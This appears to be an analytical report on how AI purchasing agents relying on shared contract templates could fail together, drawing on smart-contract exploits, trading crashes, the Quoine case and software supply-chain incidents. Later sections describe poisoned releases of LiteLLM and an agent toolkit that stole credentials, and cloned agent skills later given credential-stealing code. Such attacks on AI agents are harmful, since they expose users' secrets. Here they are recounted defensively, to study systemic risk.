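The pause periods come from ForkLog. The Block's *Berachain halts network to conduct emergency hard fork* (2025) reports that Berachain's operators deliberately stopped the network to recover users' funds. They also needed some luck, because the person holding the money on Berachain had agreed to return it, according to Crypto News Navigator's *How a Tiny Rounding Error Ignited Balancer’s $128M Multi-Chain*. Such a halt would be far harder to arrange on Ethereum, since many more people would have to agree.

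Rescuers had recovered $33 million within days, according to AMBCrypto, about a quarter of the highest estimate of the loss. Deposits at Balancer fell by $257 million, roughly twice what the attackers took from Balancer and its copies together. Customers probably withdrew money from pools that had no flaw, which would mean the shared flaw set off contagion.

Upgrades are another safeguard, but few contracts use them. Blockchain code normally can't change after release, so developers often split a contract in two. A small "proxy" holds the money and data and passes each request to a second program, which contains the instructions. If the proxy's owner can point it to a new program, the owner can fix a flaw without moving anyone's money.

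Chen, Chu and colleagues (2024), in *Proxion*, found that 54% of the 36 million live Ethereum contracts were proxies by October 2023, but 99.7% of the proxies had never changed programs. Most could not, because 89% followed a minimal design that fixes the second program's address, as in the Parity wallets. Almost 3.5 million proxies relied on the same program. Many of these may hold nothing, so the number of customers at risk may be lower.

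Pauses and upgrades carry their own risks because a person who can stop or rewrite a contract can also abuse that power or lose the password-like key that controls it. Trail of Bits lists stolen keys among the main causes of the largest thefts in 2021 and 2022. The function that destroyed Parity's library was itself a control, meant for retiring old wallets. Trail of Bits recommends limits on how much money can leave at once and delays before important changes take effect. These would reduce the damage from unforeseen errors, and a platform could apply similar limits to purchases by AI agents.

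### How far the comparison holds

People look for flaws in smart contracts because a stranger who finds one can take the money. The Balancer error was in the code for about four years before anyone used it to steal on this scale. A stranger gains nothing from an unclear delivery clause, so many flaws in ordinary templates may never cause a large loss. But some, like the carton platform's renewal clause, can cause one without an attacker.

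Smart contracts also execute before a judge can consider what the parties meant. Victims can sue only after the transfer, and only if they can identify someone to sue. In an ordinary contract, a court can interpret an unclear term or refuse to enforce it, and parties to a mistaken automated trade can ask a court to correct it. Users of prose templates therefore have more protection, at least when the loss is large enough to justify a lawsuit.

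An agent that reads prose may also notice an absurd result and stop, whereas the Balancer code carried out every trade. If a renewal clause produced an order for a million cartons, a good agent would probably ask its principal before paying. But an extra $500 of cartons looks like a normal purchase, so an agent could easily let it through.

The comparison also covers only drafting flaws. Every computer on a blockchain runs a program the same way, so smart contract failures provide no evidence about whether AI agents would misread a shared template in the same way.

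### Proposals for agents to use smart contracts

Several of these differences would weaken if AI agents made their agreements through smart contracts, as some developers want. In *Agent TCP/IP*, Muttoni and Zhao (2025) propose a system in which agents license data and creative work to one another. The seller's agent chooses terms from a standard licence that software can process, and the two agents may bargain over them. The buyer's agent accepts by creating a permanent blockchain token that records the terms. Payments and royalties can then run automatically.

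Muttoni and Zhao want to offer this as an add-on for popular agent-building tools, with default policies and templates that developers can adjust. An error in a default could reach agents from many companies. The add-on's maintainers could correct the default for later deals, but tokens that agents had already created would keep the old terms.

Courts would still have some role under the proposal. It attaches a legal agreement to the program, and the standard licence has fields for the governing law and how to settle disputes. If a royalty clause were wrong, a court could order the seller to return the money, but only after the program had made the wrong payment, perhaps thousands of times.

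The sample code in *Agent TCP/IP* includes a bad default, which sets every licence to expire on 1 January 2025. The code is only an illustration, and Muttoni and Zhao call it highly simplified, but a developer who copied it unchanged today would issue licences that had already expired.

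## Failures in automated trading

Programs were trading shares with one another, without a person approving each deal, long before AI agents began to shop. Three of their best-known failures, often cited together as a warning about automation, had different causes. In August 2007, funds lost money at the same time because they held similar investments. In May 2010, programs reacting to one another's trades drove prices down within minutes. In August 2012, Knight Capital lost $460 million because of a fault in its own software. A later case involving a Singapore cryptocurrency exchange is more similar to agents sharing a template, because it depended partly on the exchange's standard terms.

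### August 2007: funds with similar investments

Quantitative hedge funds use formulas to choose investments. Many buy the shares that a formula ranks highest and short those it ranks lowest. Shorting means borrowing shares and selling them in the hope of buying them back for less. If the whole market falls, the gains on the shorted shares should roughly cancel the losses on the others. Many of these funds also borrow money to increase their gains.

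Between 6 and 9 August 2007, some of the most successful of these funds reported record losses. Khandani and Lo (2008), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, cite a press report that one Goldman Sachs fund had lost more than 30% in a week. They suggest that one or more large funds had to sell in a hurry, perhaps to raise cash after losses on mortgages. Those sales would have lowered the prices of shares that similar funds also owned. The sellers would also have had to buy back the shares they had shorted, raising the prices of shares that similar funds were betting against. The other funds would then have lost money both on the shares they owned and on those they had bet against. To reduce their debts, they would have made the same trades, causing losses at more funds.

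Without access to any fund's records, Khandani and Lo used share prices to simulate five portfolios based on well-known formulas. They also simulated a simple market maker, a trader who is always ready to buy and sell, with a strategy that bought shares that had just fallen and shorted those that had just risen.

| Date in August 2007 | Result of the simulations | What it may mean |
|---|---|---|
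| 1st, 10:45 to 11:30 a.m. | Two portfolios suddenly fell and three rose slightly | A first, brief round of forced sales |
| 6th, until about 1 p.m. | The market maker lost money on the shares that all five formulas favoured or shorted | A larger forced sale |
| 8th and 9th | The market maker lost money in almost every industry, and an average of 0.19% every five minutes on the 8th | More sales, while real market makers withdrew their money |
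| 10th to 13th | All five portfolios returned to within 2% of their value on the morning of the 8th | The forced sales ended and new buyers arrived |

Trading volumes support this explanation. For each day, Khandani and Lo measured how much of the variation in trading volume between shares the five formulas could explain. The figure passed 10% in early August, having never passed 5% before July. Trading was therefore unusually heavy in the shares that such funds would own or short, but this doesn't show who sold or why. Khandani and Lo call their inferences "indirect, tentative, and speculative". Several managers might instead have decided separately to borrow less, without realising how many others held the same shares.

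Not every fund recovered when prices did. Khandani and Lo calculate that a fund with investments worth eight times its own money could have lost 24% by the evening of 7 August. If it had then sold investments to reduce its debt, it would have missed part of the recovery.

The funds could have suffered these losses without a faulty formula. A fund could check its own formula but could not see how many rivals had chosen the same shares. Khandani and Lo quote an analyst, Rothman, who wrote that the funds' risk models had not allowed for quantitative managers "becoming our own asset class". An agent that accepts a template is in a similar position, because it can read a clause but usually can't tell how many others depend on it. The cases differ in that the funds' losses spread by contagion, through share prices.

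### May 2010: programs that reacted to one another

On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones average of US share prices fell about 700 points and recovered within 20 minutes, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Flash Crash Panel Meets to Review CFTC-SEC Report* (2010). Staff of two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), published their findings on 30 September. The sequence below follows those findings, as set out in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. The trade publication FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* quotes the details in step 4.

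1. A fund manager used a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth $4.1 billion. The value of an E-Mini follows the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The program set its pace by the amount of trading and ignored both price and time.
2. High-frequency traders, whose programs can buy and resell within seconds, bought some of the contracts and sold them again, often to one another. This increased the amount of trading, so the fund manager's program sold faster.
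3. From 2:41 p.m., the price of the E-Mini fell about 3% in four minutes.
4. Soon after 2:45 p.m., high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds, but their total holdings grew by only about 200. The price fell another 1.7%, and orders to buy shrank to $58 million, from $6 billion at the start of the day.
5. The exchange paused trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. Buyers then returned and the price rose, even though the fund manager's program was still selling.

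The seller, Waddell & Reed, disputed its part in the crash. According to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*, the company said that its trades made up only about 1% of the day's volume and that the market normally absorbs sales of that size easily. The daily figure understates the trades' influence, because the program sold everything in about 20 minutes. But the company's second claim fits the rest of the evidence, since the fall depended on how other traders reacted.

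*The Flash Crash*, a study of trading in the E-Mini on 6 May, classes only 16 of more than 15,000 traders as high-frequency traders. They appear to have made the fall worse by reselling contracts and competing with the original sellers for the few remaining buyers. About 5.1 million contracts changed hands that day, compared with a daily average of 2.4 million over the three previous days. US authorities later charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with manipulating the same market, including on the day of the crash, by placing large orders that he meant to cancel. His orders may have added to the pressure on prices, which makes it harder to blame the crash on a single sale.

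The fund manager's program treated heavy trading as a sign that there were plenty of buyers, but much of it was the same contracts changing hands repeatedly. Purchasing agents could make a similar mistake if they took a template's popularity as evidence that it was safe. Each agent that accepted the terms would make them look safer to the next, even if none had checked the renewal clause.

### August 2012: one server with old code

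Knight Capital's trades made up about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces its failure to an unfinished update. Knight had written code to take part in an upcoming New York Stock Exchange program for small investors' orders. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. Knight meant to delete Power Peg at the same time, but a technician did not copy the new code to one of the company's eight servers, and nobody checked that every server had it.

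On 1 August, the setting switched on the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth. Power Peg split a customer's order into smaller ones and was supposed to stop once it had traded enough shares. But in 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted the shares and had not retested Power Peg afterwards, so the eighth server kept sending orders. In about 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades.

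Knight had several chances to limit the damage. Before the market opened, its systems sent staff 97 automatic emails that mentioned Power Peg, but staff did not usually review such messages. The unwanted shares went into an account with a $2 million limit, but nothing linked the limit to the system that sent the orders. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and another $3.15 billion in short positions.

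Knight bore most of the loss, but some other traders also got worse prices, while others got better ones, because in 37 stocks the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading. Knight also paid a $12 million penalty, according to the SEC (2013).

Knight's failure shows what can go wrong when some computers receive an update and others don't. It is poor evidence that uniform software is dangerous, because putting the new code on all eight servers would have prevented it. Suppose a new version of a checkout standard reuses the old field for the cancellation period but changes its unit from days to hours. An agent with the new version would read "48" as two days, while an agent with the old version would read it as 48 days and schedule its cancellation 46 days too late.

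### Quoine v B2C2: an error and an "irreversible" trade

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore and was also its main market maker, with about 98% of that business. On the concentration index, this puts H for market makers at 0.96 or more. The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) describes what happened when Quoine's own orders stopped:

1. On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed the passwords for several systems but forgot to update the program that placed its orders. The program could no longer retrieve prices from other exchanges, so it stopped placing new orders for trades between bitcoin and ether. The warning message that should have reported this was switched off.
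2. Over the next six days, other traders used up most of the orders already on the exchange.
3. Two customers, Pulsar Trading Capital and Yu Tomita, had borrowed ether from Quoine. On 19 April, the exchange's software compared their debts with the few offers left and concluded that they might not be able to repay. It automatically placed orders to buy ether for them at the best price available.
4. B2C2, another trader, used a program that based its prices on the 20 best orders on the exchange. In case there were too few, its director, Maxime Boonen, had preset a price of 10 bitcoin for one ether.
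5. B2C2's offers at about that price became the best available. The exchange completed 13 trades at 9.99999 or 10 bitcoin per ether, about 250 times the market rate of 0.04.

The two customers owed B2C2 about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether worth roughly 12 bitcoin. Pulsar had only about 13.5 bitcoin in its account, but the exchange had sold some 3,000 on its behalf because the software didn't check whether Pulsar had enough.

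At 6:15 the next morning, Boonen emailed Quoine to report a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Quoine cancelled the trades that day and took back the bitcoin. B2C2 sued and won. In February 2020, the Court of Appeal upheld its breach of contract claim by four judges to one. The court rejected B2C2's separate claim that Quoine had held the bitcoin in trust.

Quoine's standard terms, which were the same for all its users, described a filled order as "irreversible". The majority decided that this applied to Quoine as well as its customers. Quoine relied on a risk statement it had posted on its website the month before, which said it could cancel trades based on an "aberrant value". It had also reserved the right to change its terms without notice. The court held that customers still needed a reasonable way to learn of a change, and that uploading a document without telling them was not enough.

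Even if the statement had been part of the contract, the majority thought it would have covered only cases where Quoine's system produced a price the customer had not intended. Here, the programs had placed the orders they were programmed to place. An agent that collected both of Quoine's documents could easily have treated the cancellation clause as binding and repeated the mistake for every customer.

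**The programmer's knowledge.** Quoine also argued that the two customers had traded by mistake. Under Singapore law, a contract is void if one side made a mistake about a basic term and the other side actually knew about it. A court can also set a contract aside if the other side should have known about the mistake and behaved unconscionably. The other side here was B2C2, and nobody there was watching when its program made the trades.

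The majority looked at what Boonen knew from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place, because the program was deterministic, meaning it always gave the same output for the same input. They asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only someone acting by mistake would accept his preset price, and whether he meant to take advantage of that. They accepted the trial judge's finding that his main aim was to keep the program running and protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. They also thought the customers had been wrong about how reliably the exchange would work, not about a term of the contract.

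Jonathan Mance dissented and would have let Quoine cancel the trades. He thought that the majority's test required almost prophetic knowledge from a programmer and ignored the circumstances of the trades. He would have asked whether any reasonable trader who knew those circumstances could have seen the trades as anything but the result of a serious error. Boonen's email showed that he had recognised the error as soon as he saw the trades. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords", Mance wrote. He preferred a remedy that a court could refuse if, for example, B2C2 had already sold the bitcoin to an innocent buyer.

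The majority considered it artificial to imagine people reviewing a trade that both sides had chosen to leave to software. The traders could have negotiated a right to check or cancel trades but had not. The majority's approach makes results more predictable, but Mance's seems fairer when the error is obvious and easy to reverse.

Neither approach fits AI agents well. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin contrasts the deterministic programs in *Quoine* with AI that sets terms using its own "judgement". A language model's developer doesn't choose its response to every situation in advance, so what the developer knew may have little bearing on a particular contract. The majority's test would also do little to help the carton platform's buyers, because the gap in the renewal clause was an oversight, not an attempt to exploit anyone. Mance's test might not help the first buyers either, because a $500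 renewal looks like ordinary business, while a price 250 times the normal rate is plainly an error.

### Trading halts and cancelled trades

Exchanges limit errors like these mainly through trading halts and cancellation rules. A halt stops trading for a set time after a sharp price movement so that people can find out what is happening and place new orders. A cancellation rule lets the exchange undo trades made at prices far from the recent ones. Brokers must also check orders before they reach the market. An SEC rule adopted in November 2010, which Knight broke, requires their systems to block erroneous orders and orders above preset financial limits.

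Prices began to recover straight after the five-second pause in May 2010. This is encouraging evidence for halts, but not proof, because buyers might have returned anyway. In the stock market, exchanges later cancelled many of that day's most extreme trades, so some people who had sold at absurdly low prices got their shares back. An advisory committee to the two regulators then made 14 suggestions, including extending the temporary measures introduced after the crash, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*.

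Trading halts can also do harm. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that stopped all share trading after a large fall in prices. The rule closed the market early on two days, and investors appeared to be selling quickly to avoid being trapped by the next halt. China suspended the rule within a week of introducing it.

Safeguards can also fail to cover the error that occurs. Knight had a control that limited the prices of its orders, but it did not cover orders received before the market opened for the opening auction, which included the 212 customer orders. Quoine tried to cancel its trades within a day, but it had no valid rule allowing this and lost after a dispute of almost three years.

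An equivalent for contracts between agents would need several things that exchanges already have.

| Requirement | On an exchange | For contracts between agents |
|---|---|---|
| A warning sign | A sudden change in price | A surge in late cancellations or disputed charges |
| A normal result for comparison | Recent prices | Instructions that buyers recorded before the purchase |
| Someone who can act | The exchange | The platform or the payment company |
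| Authority to act | Rules that all traders have accepted | A clear clause that agents can find and that no other term contradicts |
| A short deadline | Before traders rely on the result | Before the seller ships the goods or spends the money |

The carton platform could meet most of these requirements by waiting 14 days after each renewal before it charged the buyer or printed the cartons. If the first surge of late cancellations, on 9 April, automatically paused all renewals, 1,800 orders would already have renewed, but no buyer would have paid and no cartons would need to be returned. The platform could let buyers who wanted their second batch sooner confirm it early.

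Someone would still have to decide what should trigger a pause. If the threshold were too low, a rival could stop a platform's sales by sending false complaints. If the pause covered every purchase instead of one clause, it could cut off supplies to businesses with no connection to the error. The carton platform would also have a reason to set the threshold too high, because it earns money from unwanted renewals. A payment company might be a better choice to set it, since disputed charges cost it money, but it may not see the contract terms.

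### How purchases differ from trades

The spirals of 2007 and 2010 and the pricing errors in Ross and colleagues' simulated market all depended on prices that every trader used and that responded to every trade. Most purchases, including the carton orders, don't change a common price within seconds. But agents competing for things like electricity, advertising space or the last few seats on a flight can raise the price for one another within minutes.

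Ordinary purchases are safer in this respect, but they lack one of the market's ways of correcting errors. When share prices fall too far, other traders can profit by buying, which helped prices recover within minutes in 2010 and within days in 2007. Nobody makes a similar profit by finding a bad renewal clause and reversing its effects. The buyers' losses build up more slowly than Knight's did, but they don't reverse when the market calms down.

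## Software faults that reached many users at once

Programs share components much as contracts share clauses, and faults in those components have reached millions of users. How long a fault lasts depends largely on whether users receive the component live from one source or keep their own copies. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike distributed a single file that crashed 8.5 million computers, and withdrew it 78 minutes later. A serious flaw in Log4j, a component used in thousands of other products, became public in December 2021, and developers were still downloading flawed versions in 2025.

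### CrowdStrike: the twenty-first field

CrowdStrike's Falcon program watches computers for signs of an attack. Between new versions of the program, the company sends out small files that describe the latest threats. Its engineers write each description by filling in a form, which they call a template type. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a form with one field too many:

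1. In February 2024, CrowdStrike released a form with 21 fields, but Falcon supplied only 20 pieces of information to compare with them.
2. In the tests, and in the descriptions that customers received that spring, the 21st field held a wildcard, which matches anything. Falcon therefore never had to look for the missing information.
3. On 19 July, the company sent out two more descriptions, one of which required a specific value in the 21st field. CrowdStrike's checking program passed it because that program also assumed there were 21 pieces of information.
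4. Falcon tried to read the 21st piece, went past the end of the list, and crashed Windows.

Four months of trouble-free use did not show that the 21st field worked, because nobody had used it. Similarly, a platform that tested its renewal clause only on buyers who wanted a second batch would not learn whether the cancellation period worked, because they would have no reason to cancel.

Customers could choose to keep Falcon itself one or two versions behind the latest, but according to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), that choice did not apply to the threat files. The faulty file therefore went to every Windows computer that ran a recent enough version of Falcon and was online between 04:09 and 05:27 UTC. Mac and Linux computers did not crash.

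The company withdrew the file in little more than an hour, which protected computers that connected later, but a crashed computer could not simply download the correction. GeekWire reports that the fix involved starting a machine in safe mode, a restricted form of Windows, and deleting the file. About 99% of the Windows computers running Falcon were back online by the evening of 29 July, ten days after the mistake.

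Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the file affected less than 1% of all Windows machines. It still caused broad disruption because many of CrowdStrike's customers run critical services. The next day, for instance, United Airlines was warning passengers of delays. A component with a 1% share adds only 0.0001 to the concentration index, so an index based on the number of users would not have shown how much disruption the file could cause. For contract templates, it would be safer to weight the shares by purchase value or by how many other people depend on the buyers.

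### Log4Shell: a flaw with no customer list

Log4j is a free software component that records what a program does. Volunteers maintain it under the Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit. In 2013 they accepted a feature that a user had suggested. The feature contained a flaw, later called Log4Shell, that let an attacker take control of a program by getting it to record specially written text.

An engineer at Alibaba reported the Log4j flaw to Apache on 24 November 2021. It became public on 9 December, a day before Apache released a fix. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), a US government inquiry, the response was slow partly because there was no "customer list" for Log4j. Companies had to search their own systems for it and wait for their suppliers to do the same. One US government department spent 33,000 hours on the problem, about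 16 years of full-time work for one person.

Google (2021) found the flawed Log4j component in over 17,000 Java packages (reusable pieces of software), about 4% of those in the main Java registry, a public library of packages. Most developers had not chosen Log4j themselves. It came with another package they used, often through a chain five packages long, and each package in the chain might have to be updated before the next. An earlier count that also included a related component, later found to be safe, found the flaw more than one level down the chain in over 80% of cases.

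The first fix was also incomplete. Researchers found further flaws, and Apache released three more corrected versions of Log4j 2 before the end of December, so users who had updated promptly had to update again.

The software company Sonatype has tracked the share of Log4j downloads that are vulnerable versions. A month after the flaw was disclosed, the share was 43%, according to ITPro's *Nearly half of all Log4j downloads remain critically vulnerable*. SC Media gives Sonatype's 2024 figure as 13%. The share was still about 13% in 2025, or roughly 40 million downloads, according to Sonatype's *Unnecessary Risk* (2025), so the decline seems to have stalled.

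Downloads are a rough measure because one automated system can download the same version thousands of times. Sonatype also sells tools for this problem. Studies of applications give different figures. In 2023, the security firm Veracode found the original flaw in 2.8% of the applications with Log4j that it examined, according to ITPro's *Log4j*. Another firm, Contrast Security, found vulnerable versions in 12% of Java applications in late 2024, according to ITPro's *What is the Log4Shell vulnerability?*

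Sonatype mainly blames habit. A developer selects a version, colleagues copy the settings into the next project, and nobody looks at them again. Some updates also take a lot of work. A fix for another Java component, commons-lang, came out in July 2025, but users of its old 2.6 version would have to rewrite much of their code to adopt it. Since then, 99.88% of the downloads Sonatype counted have been of the vulnerable version. Sellers could likewise resist adopting a corrected contract template if it no longer worked with their billing programs.

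Flawed copies that stayed in use for a long time have caused less damage than many experts feared. By July 2022, the Cyber Safety Review Board knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure through Log4j, although it warned that data on attacks were poor. It expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for "a decade or longer".

### A few packages that almost everyone uses

Other components have a reach similar to Log4j's. In *Small World with High Risks*, Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues (2019) studied npm, the main registry for the programming language JavaScript, as it stood in April 2018, when it held 676,539 packages. Installing an average package meant relying on about 80 others. At least 134,774 packages depended on each of the five most influential ones, directly or through a chain. Code published from the accounts of 20 maintainers, the people allowed to publish new versions,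 could reach more than half of the registry.

More recent studies of PyPI, the equivalent registry for Python, show a similar pattern. *PyPitfall* (2025) examined 378,573 packages. On average, a package directly required 2.6 others, but following every chain of dependencies led to 129.6, with some packages counted more than once because different chains led to them. *Modeling Dependency-Propagated Ecosystem Impact of Changes in Maintenance Activities* (2026) simulated changes in how well packages are maintained and attributed about 80% of the total effect to 0.10% of packages.

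The loss formula doesn't fit this situation well, because it assumes that each user relies on one template. If a program relies on 80 packages, and each has an independent 1% chance of a serious flaw, the program has about a 55% chance of containing at least one. Contracts can also rely on other documents. The carton platform's terms might adopt a carrier's delivery conditions, which might adopt a trade body's definition of "delivery". An agent that read only the platform's page would miss an error in that definition.

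Concentration also makes it easier to decide where to look. Zimmermann and colleagues calculate that carefully vetting about 140 maintainers would halve the risk from stolen accounts. Reviewing the most widely used contract clauses in the same way might also be worthwhile, but nobody knows which clauses those are.

### LiteLLM: a bad release that reached AI agents

LiteLLM is a Python package that lets a program use language models from many companies through one interface. Trend Micro reports that programs ranging from simple scripts to advanced coding agents use it, and that it had about 3.4 million downloads in a single day.

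On 24 March 2026, attackers published two versions of LiteLLM that stole passwords and other credentials. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that another shared component, a compromised copy of the security scanner Trivy, had exposed the key needed to publish new versions. LiteLLM's developers used Trivy to check their own software.

The attack was discovered early because of a mistake in the attackers' code, which kept starting new copies of itself until it crashed a computer at FutureSearch. The company then reported it to PyPI. Accounts differ on how long the bad versions were available. Dholakia and Jaff, who run LiteLLM, say in *Security Townhall Updates* (2026) that it was about 40 minutes from the first release at 10:39 UTC. The security firm Integrity360 dates FutureSearch's discovery to 11:48 and PyPI's block on downloads to 13:38, which would make it about three hours. The longer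 period seems more likely, since FutureSearch was still adding the first bad version to the warning in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) at 12:30.

Whether users received a bad version depended on their settings. Some developers "pin" their components, meaning they name the exact version to install, while others accept the latest one. According to SuperAlign, FutureSearch found that 88% of the 2,337 PyPI packages that depend on LiteLLM would have accepted a bad version. The second bad version was downloaded 32,464 times, including 23,142 times through pip, a standard installer that takes the latest version by default. LiteLLM said that people who used its official ready-made installation were not affected because it pins its components, according to a notice from the Turkish university METU.

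Similar attacks followed. On 21 October, attackers released another malicious version of LiteLLM. According to *Contained* (Dholakia, Jaffer and colleagues, 2026), all earlier versions were safe, so users who had not yet updated were unaffected. In November, two releases of Microsoft's toolkit for building agents contained code that stole credentials whenever Python started (Kovacs, 2026, *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer*).

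These were deliberate attacks, and there is no mention of a bad contract in the accounts. They are evidence of how widely a shared tool can spread a problem, but not of how often honest mistakes happen. An honest mistake could spread the same way. If a new version of a popular toolkit calculated deadlines from the delivery date instead of the order date, every agent that took the update could miss the same cancellation date, even if the contract's text and the language model were both sound.

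### Tools that change under the same name

Agents often connect to outside tools through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Anyone can list a connector, called a server, in its public registry. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) examined all 21,643 servers listed there in August 2026, including 8,900 with more than one published version.

About 41% of those 8,900 had changed in meaning or destination while keeping the same identifiers. Of these, 370 had moved to a different host under the same name, and users who had already installed them received no notice. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine, but neither the registry nor an agent can tell a routine move from a takeover. Servers that changed at all typically first did so on the day they were published. Most servers in the registry are obscure, so these figures don't show how many agents the changes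 affected.

The registry also keeps no record of the definitions that tell an agent what each tool does, so an agent could use a different tool from the one a person approved. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* describes attackers who used this kind of gap. They cloned skills, which are add-ons for AI agents, and only later added code that stole credentials. One family of these skills had 1.7 million downloads.

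A link to a shop's terms has the same weakness, unless the agent compares the text's hash with the one it saw before.

### Live terms and copied terms

CrowdStrike's file and Log4j are close to opposite extremes.

| | Live from one source | Copied into each user's product |
|---|---|---|
| Software example | CrowdStrike's threat files | Log4j |
| How an error spreads | To everyone connected, within minutes or hours | Gradually, as people make copies |
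| How a correction spreads | By the same route, if the user's system still works | One copy at a time, if the owner hears about it |
| Who knows where the error is | The publisher | Often nobody |
| Contract example | Terms that agents download from a platform for each order | A renewal clause that a hundred shops have pasted into their own terms |

Many components fall somewhere in between. Google notes that Java developers usually name an exact version, so a fix spreads only when they change that version. JavaScript developers more often accept a range of versions, which brings in fixes quickly, along with any new faults. Pinning an exact version therefore protected users of LiteLLM in March 2026, but it also helped keep flawed copies of Log4j in use.

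Unlike both kinds of software, contract terms that agents download from a platform are live only until an agent accepts them. Each accepted order then works like a copy, because it keeps the wording the agent accepted unless the contract allows later changes. If the carton platform corrects its web page on 9 April, new orders get the corrected clause, except those from agents that reuse the old file, which can happen for up to a day. The 8,000 orders that buyers have placed since 1 March keep the faulty clause.

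The hundred shops that copied the clause are in the same position as Log4j's users and the lenders that copied Compound's code. Each shop has to find out that it has the clause and replace it, and each has its own existing contracts.

### What the software remedies would mean for contracts

After the crash, CrowdStrike introduced staged releases. It now sends each new threat file to a small test group first, then to larger groups, and pauses after each to look for problems. Customers can also choose when and where to install these files.

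A platform could release new terms in the same way. If the carton platform had used its new clause for only 1% of orders, 18 orders would have renewed by 9 April instead of 1,800, at a cost of $9,000 instead of $900,000. But the test would have had to last 40 days, because the renewal clause does no visible harm for a month. A crash shows up within minutes, but a platform that moved to the next group after a day or two would have missed the problem with the clause. The platform could save time by running a simulation in which test agents place orders and the billing program's clock runs faster than real time. Under a staged release, two buyers who order on the same day may have different terms, so the platform would also have to record which version each one accepted.

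For a purchasing agent, pinning would mean accepting only a version of the terms that its principal has already reviewed. This is harder than pinning software, because a developer can run an old copy of a program for years, but a seller doesn't have to keep selling on old terms. When the platform changes its terms, a pinned agent has to stop buying until someone reviews the new version.

A short delay before updating is a milder form of pinning. Waiting one day before installing new versions would have avoided LiteLLM's bad releases in March, but it would not have helped with the renewal clause. A delay also works only if someone else installs the new version sooner and finds the fault. FutureSearch found the attack because it had installed the bad version within hours. If every user had waited a day, the attack might have gone unnoticed for a day longer.

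An inventory shortens the search for affected systems once someone finds a fault. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that the organisations that responded best to Log4Shell knew where they used Log4j. It recommended better tools for software bills of materials, which list the components inside a product. A business could keep a similar list of the contracts its agents have accepted, with the wording of each clause, the governing law, and the model and tools that the agent used. It could then search by wording for contracts with a drafting flaw, by model and tools for contracts that its agents may have misread in the same way, and by governing law for contracts that a court ruling affects.

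CrowdStrike rolled back to the previous version in 78 minutes, but the computers that had already crashed stayed broken. Similarly, if the carton platform restored its old terms on 9 April, the faulty clause would still bind 6,200 of the 8,000 buyers, although those buyers could cancel in time if someone warned them that day.

The platform could promise in advance that any correction in the buyer's favour will also apply to existing orders. The terms of those orders would again change with the template, but a new error could not make them worse for the buyer. Someone would still have to decide which changes favour the buyer, which is easier for a longer cancellation period than for a new delivery rule. The promise would also need to include refunds for buyers the platform had already charged.

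## Expert assessments of the risk and the controls they propose

Government advisers, economists, lawyers and central bankers have warned that similarly built AI agents could make the same mistake at once. They base their warnings mostly on reasoning and comparisons with finance, because they have few measurements of agents making contracts. They propose controls, such as human approval and cancellation periods, which would limit some losses. But a control written into a shared template can contain errors, just as any other clause can.

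### An Australian framework with three tiers

The Gradient Institute, an Australian research body, first studied agents inside a single organisation. Its follow-up for the Australian government, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), also covers agents that deal with outsiders. It sorts deployments into three tiers by the rules that any two agents are certain to share.

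| Tier | Example | Who can apply controls | What a company knows about the other agents' models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One insurer's agents process its claims | The company | Everything, because it chose them |
| Federated governance | Agents trade in a marketplace with common rules | The company for its own agents, the marketplace for the rest | Only what the rules make members disclose |
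| Open environments | Agents meet strangers on the open web | The company for its own agents, and otherwise only collective action | Nothing that it can verify |

The carton platform belongs in the second tier, where many of the proposed controls depend on the marketplace operator. That is a weakness here because the operator wrote the faulty clause and profits from it.

Reid and colleagues argue that a flaw in one specification can repeat in every agent built from it, which they say has no equivalent among employees who think for themselves. The speed at which flaws can spread is new, but they overstate the contrast with people, since highly paid lawyers at competing firms copied the pari passu clause for decades. Reid and colleagues' framework relies on Kim and colleagues' work with multiple-choice questions as evidence that models share errors.

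The framework's account of current practice comes from conversations with marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups. In mid-2026, these companies rarely connected agents to one another on purpose, and they gave most public-facing agents narrow tasks. The framework's descriptions of failures between organisations are therefore mostly predictions. Companies also tend not to publish the failures they catch internally, so the public record is limited.

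In one predicted failure, which closely resembles the carton dispute, two agents exchange a field such as "deadline" without noticing that they give it different meanings. Reid and colleagues suggest that the marketplace define such words for everyone. A definition would supply the missing start date, but every contract would then depend on it, so an error in it would affect them all.

They also suggest that both agents confirm the terms in a structured message before they commit. If each agent had to state the last day for cancelling, the buyer's agent would answer 9 April and the platform's 31 March, and the order could stop there. Repeating the renewal clause would not reveal this disagreement. The check would fail if both agents ran on the same model and made the same mistake.

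### What other scholars conclude

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, backed by more than 30 countries, is more general. According to Reid and colleagues, it finds that agent failures pose distinctive risks because people have fewer chances to step in, and that interactions between agents add further risks.

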